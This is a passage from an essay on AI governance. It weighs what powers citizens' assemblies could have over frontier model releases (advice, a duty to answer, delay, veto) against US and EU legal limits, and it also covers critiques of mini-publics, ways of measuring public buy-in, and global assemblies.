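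An assembly would also probably not be the right witness, because its members cannot inspect a data centre. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that specialists might be able to, because training a large model takes a great deal of computing hardware, which inspectors can detect and measure and governments can restrict. The assembly would have to rely on what these specialists told it, and a government that distrusted the specialists would have little reason to trust citizens repeating their findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses professional inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

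An assembly could still choose thresholds that belonged to no lab or government, and it could announce the inspectors' findings in public. The announcement would matter because in a stag hunt each player needs to know that the others have been reassured too, and they can't learn that from a confidential audit. But China would have to let organisers choose citizens by lot and let those citizens speak freely, and the United States would have to accept what they said, and neither seems likely soon.

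Rivals also need a witness least for the release itself, because everyone can see a public launch on the day it happens, whereas training, internal use and some partner access are hidden. A witness can also confirm that companies have kept a promise without deciding what they should promise. The stag-hunt argument therefore supports monitoring how fast companies develop their models more than it supports giving an assembly the final say over releases.

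### An assembly with limited tasks

Xiyue asks for much less in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post divides AI governance into four tasks and gives assemblies a part in three.

- **Setting values.** An assembly says what society wants from AI and how much risk it will bear for it. It can take its time over this.
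- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Specialists do this, because it takes speed and narrow expertise, and because the details might be dangerous to share.
- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials act, but within limits that an assembly has set in advance.
- **Reviewing what happened.** An assembly judges afterwards whether the institutions acted legitimately.

Under this plan, an assembly might have decided before June 2026 how long the government could suspend a model without giving reasons. Officials could have acted just as quickly, and a later assembly could have judged whether they had kept to the limit. The plan avoids wasting citizens' time or giving them tasks they cannot do well.

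Its weakness is enforcement. A government that breaks an assembly's limits may face only a critical report, and a review cannot undo an open-weight release. The limits would need to be part of a law that courts can apply. Elected legislators would then have the final say, and the assembly would influence their decision.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using the government's buying power instead. A council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three model constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Only models trained on one of the three could qualify for federal contracts. Developers could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative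 business, and he thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard.

This gives citizens real influence without a new licensing power. But members would choose among texts that others had written. CAISI would test the candidates and probably do much of the work on the training material, so a unit of the executive branch would control a good deal of what the council knew. The council would also have no say over whether companies may release models, only over how the models behave, so a developer could train a model on an approved constitution and still release it too early.

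### Advice, answer, delay or veto

"Final say" suggests that a panel either decides or doesn't, but a verdict can have several degrees of force.

| Force of the verdict | What the decision-maker has to do | What current law allows |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Companies, agencies and legislatures can all ask for it |
| Duty to answer | Accept the verdict or publish reasons for rejecting it | A developer can promise this, but neither US nor EU law requires it |
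| Delay | Wait for a fixed time after a negative verdict | A developer can agree to wait; a compulsory wait would need a new law |
| Veto | Withhold the model | A company could perhaps bind itself by contract; a public veto would need a new law and might fail in court |

Giving a citizens' jury an advisory role is easy. A US agency that sets up an advisory panel generally has to balance its membership and hold most meetings in public, which suits a jury except when it needs to discuss secret information.

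A duty to answer would add little work for developers. Anthropic, for instance, could include its reply in the Risk Reports it already publishes. The duty would not stop a developer determined to release a model, but journalists, investors and legislators could compare the developer's stated reasons with what it did later.

Delaying a release is harder because, under its own terms, the June 2026 order cannot be used as a basis for compulsory approval. The Commerce Department held models back under export rules, but those rules concern national security, and a panel's belief that small hospitals deserve earlier access would hardly count as a national security reason. In the EU, developers do not need permission to release a model, though the Commission can act afterwards.

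If US courts treat publishing an open-weight model's parameters as speech, a rule that stops publication in advance would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to justify each refusal to allow a release, promptly and under clear standards, and developers could challenge the refusal in court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate these models.

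A binding veto would face even more legal trouble. Under the US Constitution, people who exercise significant federal authority must usually be appointed in prescribed ways, which do not include selection by lottery. Courts are also suspicious when Congress gives regulatory power to private individuals. EU law similarly limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate to outside bodies. An official could formally adopt a panel's verdict, as councillors did in Cambridge, but then the official would have the final say.

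Members of the British House of Lords are unelected, and they can delay most bills for about a year but cannot normally block them for good. A citizens' panel could have a similar power to delay a release for two months, after which it would go ahead unless elected politicians blocked it. The panel's objection would then have a practical effect without letting a few dozen people overrule a parliament.

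### Can a random panel stand in for the public?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han doubt that such a panel should have much authority. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they criticise researchers who treat random selection and reasoned discussion as the main elements of democracy. In their view, mini-publics appeal to people who would like "democracy without politics".

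They argue that people accept defeat in a democracy because they expect another chance to win, and accept compromises because they will have to deal with the same opponents again. Parties, unions, churches and campaign groups make this possible because they last for years, and their members develop loyalties and learn to bargain. A jury meets for a few weekends and disbands, so if it rejects a powerful company's model, it will not be there to defend the verdict the following year.

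Farrell and Han give two examples of the lasting publics they prefer. One formed around an algorithm for allocating donor kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but had to make room for patients and donors' families. They took a decade to reach a rough consensus that most of those involved could accept. The other is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota whose groups include 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, 500 childcare centres, churches and rural workers. It belonged to a coalition that stayed together in 2023 to win a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

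The British juries that considered AI for matching kidneys to patients needed only five days, but their choice affected no patients. The American groups had to reach a lasting agreement on a rule that would help decide who lived and who died.

The American case also shows the problems with relying on lasting publics alone. A decade is far too long for a release decision. Publics also form around people who already know that they are affected, as transplant patients do. People who will lose electricity in a future cyberattack do not yet know it, so no association speaks for them. Random selection at least gives them a chance of a seat. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, also argues that politicians, experts and technology companies cannot settle these dilemmas by themselves.

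Both sides can also cite France. Xiyue praises the French climate convention for turning a distant emissions target into specific proposals. Farrell and Han write that President Macron's assemblies appear to have failed to remedy public discontent. Both claims can be true, because a panel can do good work and leave the wider public as dissatisfied as before.

Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition under some circumstances, but not replace it. Their view is a strong argument against giving a panel a veto, but a much weaker one against letting it demand an answer or a short delay, since parties and campaign groups could use the time to take up the panel's case.

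### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably. The statement did not define "strong public buy-in", so any government that wanted to use that condition, for superintelligence or for an ordinary frontier model, would have to decide how to measure it.

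Opinion polls are the cheapest way to measure public opinion. Austin cites one in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow for safeguards. At least 6 per cent must have wanted the pause but not immediate regulation, although a national pause would almost certainly require federal action. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of how people would judge different proposals.

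A vote of all users might fail because of low turnout, even though it sounds more democratic. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, and Frazier reports that low turnout doomed the experiment.

A citizens' panel gives more considered answers, but a small one measures public support imprecisely. If 57 members of a random council of 100 backed a release, the margin of error would be almost ten percentage points, so a majority of the public might still be opposed. With 1,000 participants, the margin would be about three points. A government could therefore use a large deliberative poll, like South Korea's, to measure support and a smaller jury to explain it. The government should set the required majority beforehand, ask people about specific conditions for the release, and publish separate results for the groups that would bear the most risk.

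It would also have to repeat the exercise. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s had called air pollution important and climate change a long-term problem. Politicians might have cited that conclusion for decades. Public support for a model likewise depends on what people know at the time, and they should be able to withdraw it when they learn more.

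### Users in other countries

Even strong support in one country would not show that people elsewhere accept the risk.

A global assembly would solve this in principle. If organisers drew 1,000 members in proportion to population, roughly 175 would come from India, about as many from China and about 42 from the United States. That would be fair to the world's people, but it would require the American government to let a body that was 96 per cent foreign judge its most valuable companies, and Congress seems unlikely to agree.

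Landemore was already calling for a permanent global citizens' assembly in 2024. In her August 2026 plan, she does not expect a global text to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She also suggests that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on computing power. Such penalties might work against a small country but would be much less of a threat to one that makes the best chips or models.

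Deliberation across borders has precedents. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of citizens' assemblies, counts ten European Citizens' Panels with about 2,000 randomly chosen people in all. But those panels advised EU institutions that already had authority over the countries concerned, and no institution has that kind of authority over AI worldwide.

Organisers could also use several forums instead of a single assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists, among other formats, local dialogues that follow a common framework and contribute to a global report, and a body that pays existing assemblies to consider questions about AI. These would show where countries disagree. Landemore expects the West, for instance, to emphasise privacy and precaution, and Africa and India to be more concerned with development and control of data.

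For a model that runs on the developer's computers, countries can act on these differences, because each can decide whether to allow the service within its borders. People in a country that refuses could still suffer from attacks launched elsewhere, but they would at least have made their own decision about the service. An open-weight release removes even that choice, because approval in one country is enough to make the model available everywhere. Suppose developers in ten countries each have a similar model ready to publish, and each country asks its own panel, which has only a one-in-ten chance of approving. If the panels decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is about 65 per cent.
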